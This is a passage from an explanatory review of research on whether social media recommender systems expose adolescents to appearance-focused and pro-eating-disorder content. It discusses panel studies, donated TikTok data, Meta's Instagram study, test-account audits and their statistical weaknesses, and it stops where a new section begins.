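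Dubicka and colleagues conclude from longitudinal research that internalization and upward comparison, rather than exposure itself, drive the link between social media and poor body image. The Czech data give this only partial support. When teenagers had internalized appearance ideals more than usual, they were somewhat more dissatisfied six months later in both intervals (β = 0.13 and 0.18). Neither estimate quite reached significance (p = 0.072 and 0.066), though two similar results are more suggestive than one. But more activity than usual didn't predict more internalization, so the data didn't support the first step in the proposed path from content to dissatisfaction.

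Internalization in the second wave predicted more comparison and more activity in the third. Neither link appeared between the first and second waves, and the model included 24 cross-lagged paths, about one of which would be significant by chance.

Other random-intercept studies had different results. Kvardova and colleagues cite one by Schreurs and Vandenbosch, who also found no consistent within-person effect of interacting with appearance content and suggested habituation as a possible reason. *Longitudinal Associations Between Adolescents’ mHealth App Use, Body Dissatisfaction, and Physical Self-Worth* examined health app use in 2,500 adolescents. Use in the first wave had almost no correlation with body dissatisfaction in any wave (−0.002 to 0.02).

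By contrast, *The impact of social media use on appearance self-esteem* (Steinsbekk) found a within-person effect. Girls who engaged more than usual with other people's posts at age 10 had lower appearance self-esteem than usual at 12, and the same happened between 12 and 14. There was no such effect for boys or for activity centered on the children's own posts, and appearance self-esteem didn't predict later use.

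The children in that study were younger at the start than most of the Czech sample, and the surveys were two years apart instead of six months. Either a slow effect on young girls or puberty could explain both results. A girl who matures early may become more active on social media and less happy with her looks around the same time, and a random intercept can't remove that kind of change.

### What can hide a real effect

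Nearly all these studies ask people to report their own exposure, which people do poorly. A meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, which Zheng and Zhao cite, found only moderate correlations between self-reported media use and use logged by software. Random error in the exposure measure generally makes an effect look smaller, and analyzing changes within each person makes this worse. Suppose that half the variation in people's answers reflects their usual levels, 30% reflects real changes and 20% is error. Once the model removes the usual levels, error makes up 40% of the remaining variation.

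The questions may also not measure exposure to recommended content. The Czech questions covered people the teenagers followed, but a recommender system can fill a feed with videos from strangers. Half the questions were about the teenagers' own behavior. Someone who silently watched hundreds of recommended workout videos could therefore get a low score.

There is little agreement on what to measure instead of the amount of use. In *Time Out*, Sursely, Baran and colleagues (2025) identified 217 studies of social media and adolescent mental health, of which 133 measured only how long or how often people used it. They compare this to studying the risks of school by counting the hours pupils spend there. The other 84 studies used 85 different measures, and fewer than half offered evidence that their measures were valid.

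A six-month gap between waves can also hide an effect. In the accumulation model, if 95% of an effect persisted from each day to the next, less than 0.01% would be left after six months. About 98.7% would have to persist each day for a tenth of the effect to last that long. Continued heavy exposure would renew the effect, but in the Czech survey a rise in activity in one wave did not predict higher activity in the next. The coefficients therefore mostly measure aftereffects. Harm that lasted only as long as the heavy use would appear as a link between activity and dissatisfaction within the same wave, and that link can't show which came first.

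Kvardova and colleagues raise the same concern about timing and recommend more frequent surveys and studies lasting several years. They also point out that their survey waves alternated between June and December, and that teenagers may be more sensitive about their bodies in summer, when they wear less.

Dropout is another problem. Only 1,102 of the 2,500 Czech adolescents, or 44%, completed the third wave. Between the second and third waves, each extra point of appearance activity on the five-point scale lowered the odds of staying by about a fifth. The analysis kept the earlier answers of those who left, which prevents bias if the recorded answers account for who leaves, but not if teenagers leave because their body image has just got worse. In the Dutch study, 604 of the 1,294 adolescents who completed the first survey answered all the relevant questions in both surveys.

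A small average effect can hide a larger effect on a minority. If a rise in activity made one teenager in ten more dissatisfied by 0.4 standard deviations and left the others unchanged, the average effect would be 0.04. The Czech estimate for the second interval was also 0.04, but it is equally compatible with no effect on anyone. Few of the Czech adolescents were unhappy with their bodies, and people who are unhappy with their bodies react most strongly in experiments. Kvardova and colleagues suggest that appearance activity may worsen body image in some teenagers and improve it in others.

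### What can create a false one

The random-intercept model removes the influence of a person's stable characteristics, even unmeasured ones, which *Comparing findings from the random‐intercept cross‐lagged panel model* describes as its main advantage for causal questions. Critics reply that many important influences change over time. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* argues that the model can't deal with time-varying confounding and so doesn't justify strong causal conclusions. Marginal structural models can adjust for this confounding if researchers have measured the changing factors.

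*Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* describes how this can happen when a changing state affects both measures and carries over from one wave to the next. For example, a long spell of low mood might make a teenager scroll more and also feel worse about their body. Suppose that neither deviation affects the other, that mood accounts for half the variation in each and noise for the other half, and that mood correlates at 0.6 from one wave to the next. The model would still estimate a β of 0.2 in both directions, because activity and dissatisfaction are each partial indicators of a mood that also affects the next wave.

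Kvardova and colleagues adjusted for depressive mood measured only in the first wave, because a model in which mood varied over time was too complex to fit. Confounding by mood would normally make content look harmful, so it is a more serious objection to Steinsbekk's positive result than to the Czech study's null result. Mood could not easily have hidden an effect in the Czech data, but another factor that changed over time could have. For example, a teenager who joins a sports club might follow more fitness accounts and also feel better about their body.

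Another criticism, made in *Unmasking artifactual links*, is that these models assume researchers have included every confounder and measured it without error, which is never true of questionnaires. According to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, some work suggests that a wrong model can make the between-person part partly illusory, and that estimates from small samples are unstable with fewer than four waves. Most of the body image studies had three waves. A slow decline over years could also look like a stable personal level in a one-year survey, which is another reason not to treat the Czech correlation of −0.02 as final.

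### Owning a phone at 12

*Smartphone Ownership and Eating Disorder Symptoms in Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent cohort study of eating disorder symptoms. It used data on 8,957 American adolescents from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, about 70% of whom had their own smartphone at 12. The researchers compared the symptoms that owners and non-owners reported at 14, including "compensatory behaviors", which are inappropriate attempts to prevent weight gain, such as vomiting. They didn't examine what content the adolescents saw.

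| Symptom at 14 | Phone at 12 | No phone at 12 | Adjusted risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binge eating | 9.2% | 6.5% | 1.67 (1.11–2.52) |
| Compensatory behaviors | 20.5% | 12.7% | 1.50 (1.16–1.94) |
| Worry about weight gain | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.02 (0.51–2.05) |
| Self-worth tied to weight | 7.8% | 3.5% | 2.03 (1.28–3.19) |
| Any of these | 24.2% | 15.5% | 1.49 (1.19–1.87) |

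A risk ratio of 1.49 means that owners were 49% more likely to report a symptom than comparable non-owners. The comparison adjusted for sex, race, ethnicity, family income, parents' education, study site, puberty, body weight, parental monitoring, and symptoms of depression and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It also adjusted for ownership of tablets, laptops, iPods and smartwatches, and for eating disorder symptoms at 12. The ratio of the raw percentages is 1.56, so the adjustments changed the overall result little.

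This association is substantial, and weak confounding would not explain it away. To do that, an unmeasured factor would need risk ratios of about 2.3 (the E-value) with both phone ownership and later symptoms, beyond everything the researchers adjusted for. Ratios of about 1.7 would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. Nagata and colleagues name bullying and emerging mental health problems among the influences they didn't account for. Parents who buy phones early may also differ in how they talk about food and weight.

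Missing data could matter too. In the study, 799 adolescents had a symptom at 14, or 21.6% after weighting the sample to resemble the US population. Unless the weighting changed that share much, only about 3,700 of the 8,957 can have had symptom data at that age.

Adjusting for symptoms at age 12 may also have removed part of the phone's effect, because owners already had more symptoms at that age (16.1% compared with 11.3%) and some had probably owned a phone for years.

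Even if early ownership does cause symptoms, the study can't show that images of bodies are responsible, because Nagata and colleagues had no information on what the adolescents watched or how they used their phones. A phone also brings group chats, bullying, games and lost sleep, and poor sleep may affect appetite and so binge eating. At the start, 46% of the non-owners had a tablet and 16% had an iPod, and many presumably got a phone before they turned 14. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of earlier and later phone ownership than of exposure and no exposure.

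The pattern of symptoms doesn't identify the cause either. Appearance-focused content could explain why owners were twice as likely to tie their self-worth to their weight. But it should also have made them worry more about gaining weight, and the adjusted ratio for that worry was close to 1. However, so few adolescents reported this worry that a doubling of the risk remains possible.

Studying children around the time they get a phone would be more informative. *Smartphone acquisition as an inflection point in early adolescence digital exposome* does this with the same American cohort. It takes children who had no smartphone at one yearly assessment and compares those who had one a year later with those who still did not, adjusting for their mental health before any of them had a phone. The comparison therefore avoids treating early harm from a phone as part of a child's starting condition.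 But parents still choose when to buy the phone, and two children who get one in the same month may see entirely different videos.

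## Records of what recommenders showed people

Platforms log what they show each user, so researchers need not rely on what people remember seeing. In data donation, users request their activity records from a platform and give them to researchers. A platform's own staff can also analyze its logs.

Either source gives different results from a keyword search, which is how most studies of TikTok content find their videos. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), which searched TikTok and Twitter for posts about eating disorders, points out that this method samples what people post, not what users see. A search may find many posts about fasting that never appear in a particular user's feed.

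### From a data request to an exposure measure

A data donation starts in the app, where the user asks TikTok for a copy of their data. InsideOut Institute's *A study of TikTok use*, a 2023 recruitment notice for a University of Melbourne project, said the file might take several days to arrive. Volunteers then uploaded a month of records to a research website and answered questions about their body image and eating disorder symptoms. Some projects first remove data they don't need. The website for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) deleted private messages and IP addresses before accepting a file.

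The file lists each video's web address and when the user saw it, but not what the video is about, so researchers have to retrieve that information themselves. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, used a script that collected hashtags and recorded whether the participant had liked the video. The script kept changing its IP address and spaced its requests as a person might, so that TikTok would not block it. Videos that TikTok or their creators have since deleted are hard to recover this way. TikTok tries to remove pro-anorexia videos, so these are probably overrepresented among the missing ones.

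The researchers next label each video, for instance as dieting, exercise or neither. They can then calculate two measures of each person's exposure: the number of videos in a category and the category's share of the feed. Sixty dieting videos are 1% of a feed of 6,000 videos but 10% of a feed of 600. If each video does a little harm, the number matters more, but if other videos dilute the effect, the share may matter more. Finally, the researchers match each person's exposure to their survey answers.

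A platform can skip the request and the retrieval. It also has records of how long people watched, and it can include videos that it later removed. But outsiders can seldom check its work.

### A month of TikTok feeds

The best-known study of donated data, *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. Participants received an average of roughly 370 videos a day each.

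The team used statistical models to estimate how much likelier TikTok was to deliver four kinds of video to people with eating disorders. "Toxic" videos were those resembling pro-anorexia content. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a psychotherapist's article, quotes the results:

| Type of video | Difference in delivery | Ratio to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.5 |
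| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

The two groups spent statistically indistinguishable amounts of time on TikTok, according to *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review that Griffiths also led. Measuring only screen time would therefore have shown no difference between them. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, similarly found no association between screen time and eating disorder symptoms in questionnaires from 230 students. But students who engaged more with videos about looks and eating said that TikTok recommended more of them, and this was associated with more upward comparison and more symptoms.

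The 44-fold difference in the table concerns a rare kind of video. *Blurring the Boundaries* gives counts for 42 people with eating disorders, who may be the same people that figure describes. They received an average of 5,871 videos each in a month, of which 39 were pro-eating-disorder, and half the participants received fewer than 14 such videos. If controls received a forty-fourth of the average of 39, they saw less than one a month. Exposure varied widely among the participants, and pro-eating-disorder videos made up a fifth of one person's feed.

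Appearance-oriented videos could account for much more of the difference in what people saw, even though their ratio is smaller. If controls saw 200 of them a month, for example, a ratio of 2.5 would mean that each person with an eating disorder saw 300 more, most of which would presumably break no rules.

In the 2024 study, people whose feeds were more skewed towards the four categories had more severe symptoms. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no such link for pro-eating-disorder videos. Symptom severity correlated at −0.01 with the number of these videos and at 0.08 with their share of the feed. The two results are compatible because everyone in the 2026 analysis was ill, so symptoms varied less than in a sample that included healthy people. With 42 participants, the study also had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.41 or more.

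### Likes and other signals

*TikTok and Eating Disorders* reports that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, for instance by liking them, but much more likely to receive them. If people received these videos because they had liked similar ones, the two differences would probably be similar in size. Griffiths and his co-authors infer that the recommender responds mainly to passive signals such as watch time. They warn that people are unlikely to see fewer harmful videos just by no longer liking them.

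That inference about likes is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the algorithm, rather than the user, drives exposure. Likes are only one of the signals the review lists, along with replays, pauses, swipe speed, searches, hashtag clicks and visits to creators' profiles. A woman with anorexia might watch a video about fasting three times and not like it, because she disapproves of it or doesn't want anyone to know, but her viewing would still have shaped her feed.

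Comparing delivery with likes can also mislead, because people can like only what the system shows them, and the system has already chosen those videos to suit them. Suppose that 40 of 100 people with eating disorders enjoy dieting videos, compared with 10 of 100 controls. A perfect recommender would send the same number of these videos to each person who enjoys them and none to anyone else. If those people liked one in ten of the videos they received, both groups would have a 10% like rate, but the group with eating disorders would receive four times as many videos. Users' tastes would explain the whole difference in delivery, yet the comparison would make the algorithm look responsible.

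Donated files could provide better evidence, because the time between one video and the next is a rough measure of how long someone watched. Researchers could check whether a person lingered on dieting videos before being shown more of them. Earlier recommendations would still have shaped that behavior, though. Audits with test accounts avoid this problem by fixing the behavior in advance.

Even if watch time explained everything, that wouldn't mean people had deliberately chosen their feeds. In interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, young people who had had eating disorders described watching a single video and then finding it hard to escape more of the same. They were recalling events that no one had logged, but their account fits a system that recommends more of whatever people spend time watching.

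### Meta's study of Instagram

Meta studied the same question with its own logs. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* describes an unpublished internal document. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The researchers then reviewed samples of what these teenagers had seen on Instagram over three months.

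The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, which included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or related to disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram doesn't ban such material, according to the Oman Observer's account of the study. This content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. If all the teenagers saw equal numbers of posts, those 223, about a fifth of the group, received more than two-fifths of this content.

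Meta's researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad about their bodies, since teenagers who already felt that way might have sought the posts out. Andy Stone, the spokesman who had dismissed Project Mercury's findings, said the research showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people and making its products safer. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and its findings disturbing. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content.

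The study does support the second half of that claim, because the teenagers who felt worse saw more of the content. It is harder to say whether Instagram singled them out for their vulnerability, since a system that only predicts watch time could produce the same threefold gap.

Another difficulty is that the survey question was about how teenagers felt after using Instagram, not how satisfied they were with their bodies. A teenager who dislikes their body because of remarks at school might be counted among "the others". A teenager whose feed is full of models may also be more likely to blame Instagram for feelings that have several causes. The gap therefore can't be read as the difference between dissatisfied and satisfied teenagers.

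The two studies had similar findings even though one used volunteers' files and the other a company's logs, and they covered different platforms and mostly different degrees of distress. The gap on Instagram was also of the same order as those for dieting, exercise and appearance-oriented videos on TikTok. It is now fairly well established that people who are struggling with body image receive more appearance-focused content, but neither study shows how much of their distress comes from it.

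### Deciding what a video is

All these figures depend on how the content was labeled. *Blurring the Boundaries* labeled videos by hashtag. To catch deliberate misspellings such as "proaana", software searched for tags that were at least 95% similar to known ones, and the researchers removed false matches by hand. About a quarter of the videos they identified carried both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags. They categorized these separately and left them out of the main analysis, though including them did not change the pattern of results.

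Hashtags are an unreliable guide to content. The same team examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something likely to reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. Other videos have no revealing hashtag. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video that combines an empty bowl with the word "breakfast", a slow song about wanting a perfect body, and the hashtag "#3D". The tag is code for "ED", or eating disorder, but moderators can't block it because people also use it for three-dimensional modeling. Each element is harmless alone, so judging items separately can miss the harm even within a single video.

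The coded words and images used in eating disorder content also change. Shaveet and colleagues describe pictures of fawns that romanticize frailty, and videos of Korean pop stars overlaid with a user's weight, which were less common before the early 2020s. They propose a dataset that clinicians and people who know the current slang would keep updating together. Their collection of annotated TikTok videos, EDTT, covers only one year. A larger one, EDTok, contains more than 43,000 videos related to eating disorders, according to *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, but any fixed collection will become dated.

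Researchers also differ in what they count as harmful content. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) includes dieting, counting calories and exercising to reach a goal among the themes of pro-eating-disorder content, while Griffiths and colleagues counted dieting and exercise separately from toxic videos. The same feed could therefore look far more dangerous in one study than in the other.

Experts agree fairly well on what a video is about but much less on how harmful it is. In *The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026), sixteen clinicians and body image researchers labeled 2,210 TikTok videos found by searching for muscular fitness terms such as "swole" and "aggressive cut". Two people judged each video. After discussing their disagreements, the pairs agreed well on the main category, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa for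 the exact subcategory was 0.58 to 0.81. On a five-point scale of likely harm to a young male viewer, agreement was only 0.41 on a similar measure. The clinicians also judged 29% of the videos irrelevant, so a study that counted every search result as exposure would have overstated it.

### What labeling errors do to the results

Relevant videos that the labels miss do not bias a ratio between groups if the proportion missed is the same in each, but they do distort the estimated effect of a single video. If the labels miss half of the relevant videos, each one counted stands for two, and its apparent effect doubles.

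False alarms matter most when the content is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 videos in the feeds of people with eating disorders are pro-eating-disorder, compared with 2 of every 10,000 in the feeds of controls, a fiftyfold difference. A labeling method that finds 80% of these videos but also wrongly flags one in every thousand others would flag about 90 in the first group and 12 in the second, shrinking the difference to less than eightfold. The 44-fold difference on TikTok might therefore be an underestimate.

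But errors can also exaggerate a difference if they are more common in one group. Recovery videos made up 3.3% of the average feed in *Blurring the Boundaries*, or 330 in every 10,000 videos. Suppose that a method misclassifies a tenth of recovery videos as pro-eating-disorder, and that controls see only 10 recovery videos in every 10,000. If both groups saw just 2 pro-eating-disorder videos in every 10,000, the method would count 35 for people with eating disorders and 3 for controls, a nearly twelvefold difference.

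Researchers can measure such errors by having experts check a random sample from each group's feeds. They would need to repeat the check in a study that lasts for months, because exposure would otherwise seem to fall whenever users switched to new slang.

### Who hands over their data

Most people who are asked to donate their platform records don't. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* invited all 1,590 people who had completed a survey about TikTok to share their records. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never came back, most likely because of privacy concerns, which left at most 227 people, or 14%.

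The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. In a hypothetical example, dieting videos make up 5% of the feed for half of people with eating disorders, and 1% for the other half and for everyone else. The true average for people with eating disorders is then 3%, three times that of the controls. If the people whose feeds are 5% dieting videos are twice as likely to donate, perhaps because the videos worry them, the study's average for people with eating disorders will be 3.7%. If shame makes them half as likely to donate, it will be 2.3%.

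Recruitment can also affect whose feeds are recorded. The 2023 notice told volunteers that the research was about appearance-oriented videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* recruited partly through eating disorder support organizations, whose members may be especially likely to look for recovery content. In that study, people who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-eating-disorder videos (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for total videos). People with eating disorders who don't seek support online might have quite different feeds.

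Volunteer bias is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference in dieting videos, let alone a 44-fold difference in toxic ones, but it could easily distort the much smaller associations between exposure and severity. Meta used its own logs, so teenagers did not have to request and upload a file, but they could still decline the survey.

### Which came first

The people with eating disorders in the 2024 study had already been diagnosed when they donated a month of data, so their feeds may have been full of dieting videos because of their illness. The videos could still have made recovery harder, even if they didn't cause the illness.

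To separate these possibilities, researchers need repeated records of both the feed and the person. *A Study of Tiktok Use*, a notice from Australia's National Eating Disorders Collaboration (NEDC), describes a study that the University of Melbourne team designed to collect them. Participants are Australians aged 16 or over with a current eating disorder diagnosis. Every evening for 28 days, they answer questions about their thoughts and behavior concerning eating, exercise and appearance. They also complete a longer survey and upload their TikTok data every 28 days for six months.

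Because the files record when each video appeared, the researchers could compare a person's evening answers on days with many appearance-focused videos and days with few. They could also check whether any difference lasted until the next evening. This would directly estimate how quickly effects fade in ordinary use, the quantity (r) on which the accumulation model depends. The six monthly rounds could show whether being shown more of these videos precedes worse symptoms, follows them, or both. The rounds would also supply the intermediate measurements that marginal structural models require.

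In this design, a link within one day between lingering on dieting videos and feeling worse that evening would still be ambiguous, because a bad morning could cause both. Participants also know that researchers will see their feeds, so they may scroll differently. Because every participant has an eating disorder diagnosis, the study can address whether videos worsen or prolong a disorder but not whether they start one.

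The team had not published any results by early December 2026. InsideOut Institute gave 11 August 2026 as the closing date for recruitment, so anyone who joined in the final days would not finish until February 2027.

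## Audits with test accounts

In a test-account audit, researchers script an account's behavior in advance and record what the recommender sends it. Unlike people who donate their records, scripted accounts have no tastes or illnesses. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they watch, the recommender's response to what they watched explains any reliable difference between their feeds.

### The steps, and the need for identical controls

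Suppose researchers want to know what TikTok recommends to a teenager who watches workout videos to the end. They create twenty accounts with the same stated age, sex, country and type of phone, and run them all at the same hours. Ten accounts watch every workout video in full and skip everything else within two seconds. The other ten skip everything. A script logs each video's address, its position in the feed and the time. People or software then label the videos, ideally without knowing which account received them. The researchers compare the share of appearance-focused videos in the two groups after 50 videos, after 100, and so on.

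Audits need several identical accounts in each group because even identical accounts get different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts at the same time with the same settings and behavior, and compared the hashtags on the videos each received. The average overlap was 10%. Among all the control accounts that shared a setup, it ranged from 2% to 28%.

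Auditors can mistake chance for personalization if they don't measure how much feeds vary between identical accounts. For example, appearance-focused videos might make up 12% of one account's feed after it watches workouts, and 8% of another's after it skips them. With 1,000 videos in each feed, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.003). But if ten identical skipping accounts ranged from 5% to 13%, the 12% would be unremarkable. Videos in the same feed aren't independent, so adding accounts usually improves an audit more than adding videos.

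### YouTube's "Up Next" panel

The best-known audits of eating disorder content come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It published the report *Up Next* on 14 July 2026. According to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), CCDH tested YouTube with simulated accounts of 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU. One in nine recommendations was for a harmful eating disorder video, down from one in three in 2024.

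Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a republished BBC report, describes the British test. The researchers opened ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image and examined 100 videos that YouTube suggested next. One in ten was harmful, compared with one in four in 2024. The American and European tests had similar results. If each of them also examined 100 videos, the headline figure of one in nine represents about 33 of 300 videos.

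For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) searched for 20 terms related to eating disorders and chose 100 "seed" videos that it judged harmful. Researchers opened each video from a test account registered as a 13-year-old American girl and recorded the first ten recommendations beside it. At least two researchers agreed on every label. "Harmful" meant that a video appeared to break YouTube's own rules, for example by glorifying eating disorders or showing extreme calorie restriction. CCDH (2025) repeated the test with ten seed videos and an account located in Ireland.

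| Test | Recommendations | Harmful | Any eating disorder or weight-loss video |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 1,000 | 34% | 64% |
| Ireland, 2024 | 100 | 33% | 72% |
| UK, 2024 | 100 | about 25% | – |
| UK, 2026 | 100 | about 10% | – |

CCDH's campaign page, *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, presents the 2026 result as one in nine recommendations "to young girls". That wording is too broad, because the test measured only what YouTube recommends beside videos about dieting or eating disorders. Most recommendations to girls appear beside other videos, where the share could be far lower. Opening cooking or music videos from the same account would have provided a baseline.

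In the 2024 tests, CCDH cleared the account's history before each new seed video, so every result shows a single step from one video to the next. YouTube says it limits repeated recommendations of some fitness and weight videos to teenagers, but tests that erase the history can't show whether it does, or whether a feed gets worse over a week.

The sample is small for measuring a trend. If the 100 British recommendations were independent, the fall from 25% to 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 percentage points. But ten recommendations beside the same video tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, the interval would run from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 35. The fall from one in three to one in nine across all three places is harder to explain by chance. Milder seed videos could still explain part of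 it, since YouTube may have removed the worst videos from its search results in the meantime.

Google, which owns YouTube, removed the videos featured in the report for breaking its rules, which suggests that CCDH had labeled at least those videos correctly. In 2024, by contrast, YouTube took no action on 81 of 100 videos that CCDH reported to it.

Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said the fall showed that YouTube could make its recommendations safer (Gutelle, 2026, *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do*). One of CCDH's researchers credited regulation. Harmful recommendations also fell in the US, where the British and European laws don't apply, so the comparison can't establish that regulation caused the fall. YouTube may have changed its system everywhere because of those laws, or for other reasons.

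The last column of the table may matter more for cumulative harm than the headline figure. In the American test, 294 of the 1,000 recommendations were about eating disorders or weight loss but were not harmful in CCDH's judgment. They included a Stanford lecture on calories and a film about recovery, but also ordinary diet videos. A fall in rule-breaking videos doesn't show whether recommendations of this kind also fell.

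### Accounts that keep their history

Other campaign groups have let accounts build up a history. In 2022, CCDH researchers posed as teenagers in four countries on TikTok and liked videos about self-harm and eating disorders to see how the algorithm would respond, according to The Star's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022). In *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, Little (2026) tested a single account about seven months after TikTok blocked searches for #SkinnyTok, a hashtag associated with extreme thinness.

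In 2026 the charity Plan International UK ran six TikTok accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 16. According to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*, the charity found that the feeds became "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes. Girls' accounts received videos promoting unrealistic beauty standards, while boys' accounts received videos glorifying wealth and physical strength. More harmful material could appear in under two hours. One account, for a 13-year-old girl interested in music, dance and drama, received videos about sadness and then about suicide and self-harm. Plan said TikTok reviewed the content the charity had reported and found no breach of its guidelines.

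Six accounts are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. The press report omits the number of videos, the rules the accounts followed and the definition of harm. If the testers lingered on different videos in the girls' and boys' accounts, their own behavior could have produced much of the gender difference.

In spring 2025, five volunteers aged 18 to 22 tested Instagram's Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings, for Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*. Each ran one fictional teenager's account on a new phone for up to an hour a day for two weeks. Four accounts followed ten popular accounts about health, dieting or fitness, plus ten about hobbies such as tennis. The fifth, the control, followed only the ten celebrities and brands with the most followers. The volunteers could like, comment on and save posts as they normally would, but couldn't search or follow anyone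 new.

Four of the five accounts received recommendations related to body image or disordered eating. On one, the content moved from fitness to dieting, and by the sixth day the volunteer reported posts that promoted disordered eating. The volunteer running the fifth account, for a fictional boy who followed supplement companies, flagged only two items in two weeks, one sexual and one about alcohol, so the control account must have been among the four. Following fitness accounts was not necessary to receive such content, and one control account is too few to show whether following them made a difference.

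Accountable Tech deliberately gave the volunteers no definition of harmful content and asked them to use their discretion. Their judgments show what young adults find disturbing, but the accounts can't be compared because each had its own operator, judge and fictional owner. The operators had also received a warning about the content they might see.

### Whether results can be reproduced

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier academic audits of TikTok. One team's published code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer accessible. TikTok had also changed, with advertisements now making up about one in four items and live streams one in twenty. In the main setup, each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart, alongside a control.

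The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. Three and a half years later, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The average overlap between the feeds of identical accounts had also fallen from 35% to 10%.

The reversal may have occurred because TikTok ignored some of the actions the audit was testing, not because its algorithm changed. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts used only through TikTok's website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Researchers who find no response to likes need to check that the platform registered them.

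TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Platforms have good reasons to remove fake accounts, but if they treat suspected bots differently before banning them, an audit may record feeds that no real user would get.

The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Accounts in different countries had almost nothing in common under a strict measure of shared hashtags. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, these accounts were about 65% similar, compared with 80% to 90% for accounts in the same country. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that findings from one-off audits often hold only briefly, and they call for repeated audits. CCDH's YouTube tests have faults, but they do provide a second measurement.

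### Copying an account to test feed controls

A user who no longer wants fitness videos can skip them or press "Not Interested". To compare the effects of these two actions, researchers need accounts with the same viewing history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to copy that history from one account to another. The TikTok app sends the company messages about each video a user watches. The team recorded these messages, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a trial run, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

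In the main experiment, an account first searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on its "For You" page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was fitness, 76 of the 200 videos were on it, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything. A language model labeled the videos using their descriptions and hashtags, and its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of fitness decisions. "Fitness" included health and exercise generally, so not all of these videos focused on appearance.

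The team first compared the two controls on copies of a cooking account:

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Share of the next videos about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button brought the feed close to that of a new account. In five further runs for each topic, it worked better than skipping in three for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. But it is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Mozilla's earlier *Does this button work?* concluded that YouTube's controls don't effectively prevent unwanted recommendations.

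Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the copies start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when an account received significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that kept rejecting them. Fitness videos relapsed in four of five runs among accounts that had skipped them, and in two of five among accounts that had used the button. Someone trying to avoid diet videos could therefore bring them back by briefly watching them again.

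But a recommender that ignored renewed interest would also frustrate people who had changed their minds. The accounts had stopped pressing the button and were also watching every fitness video to the end. A more revealing comparison would include a new account that started watching fitness videos at the same time. If the old account's feed filled with fitness videos faster, that would suggest TikTok had kept a record of the earlier interest. The significance tests also treated hundreds of videos from one or two accounts as independent, which makes individual results look more certain than they are.

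### Searching for the worst route

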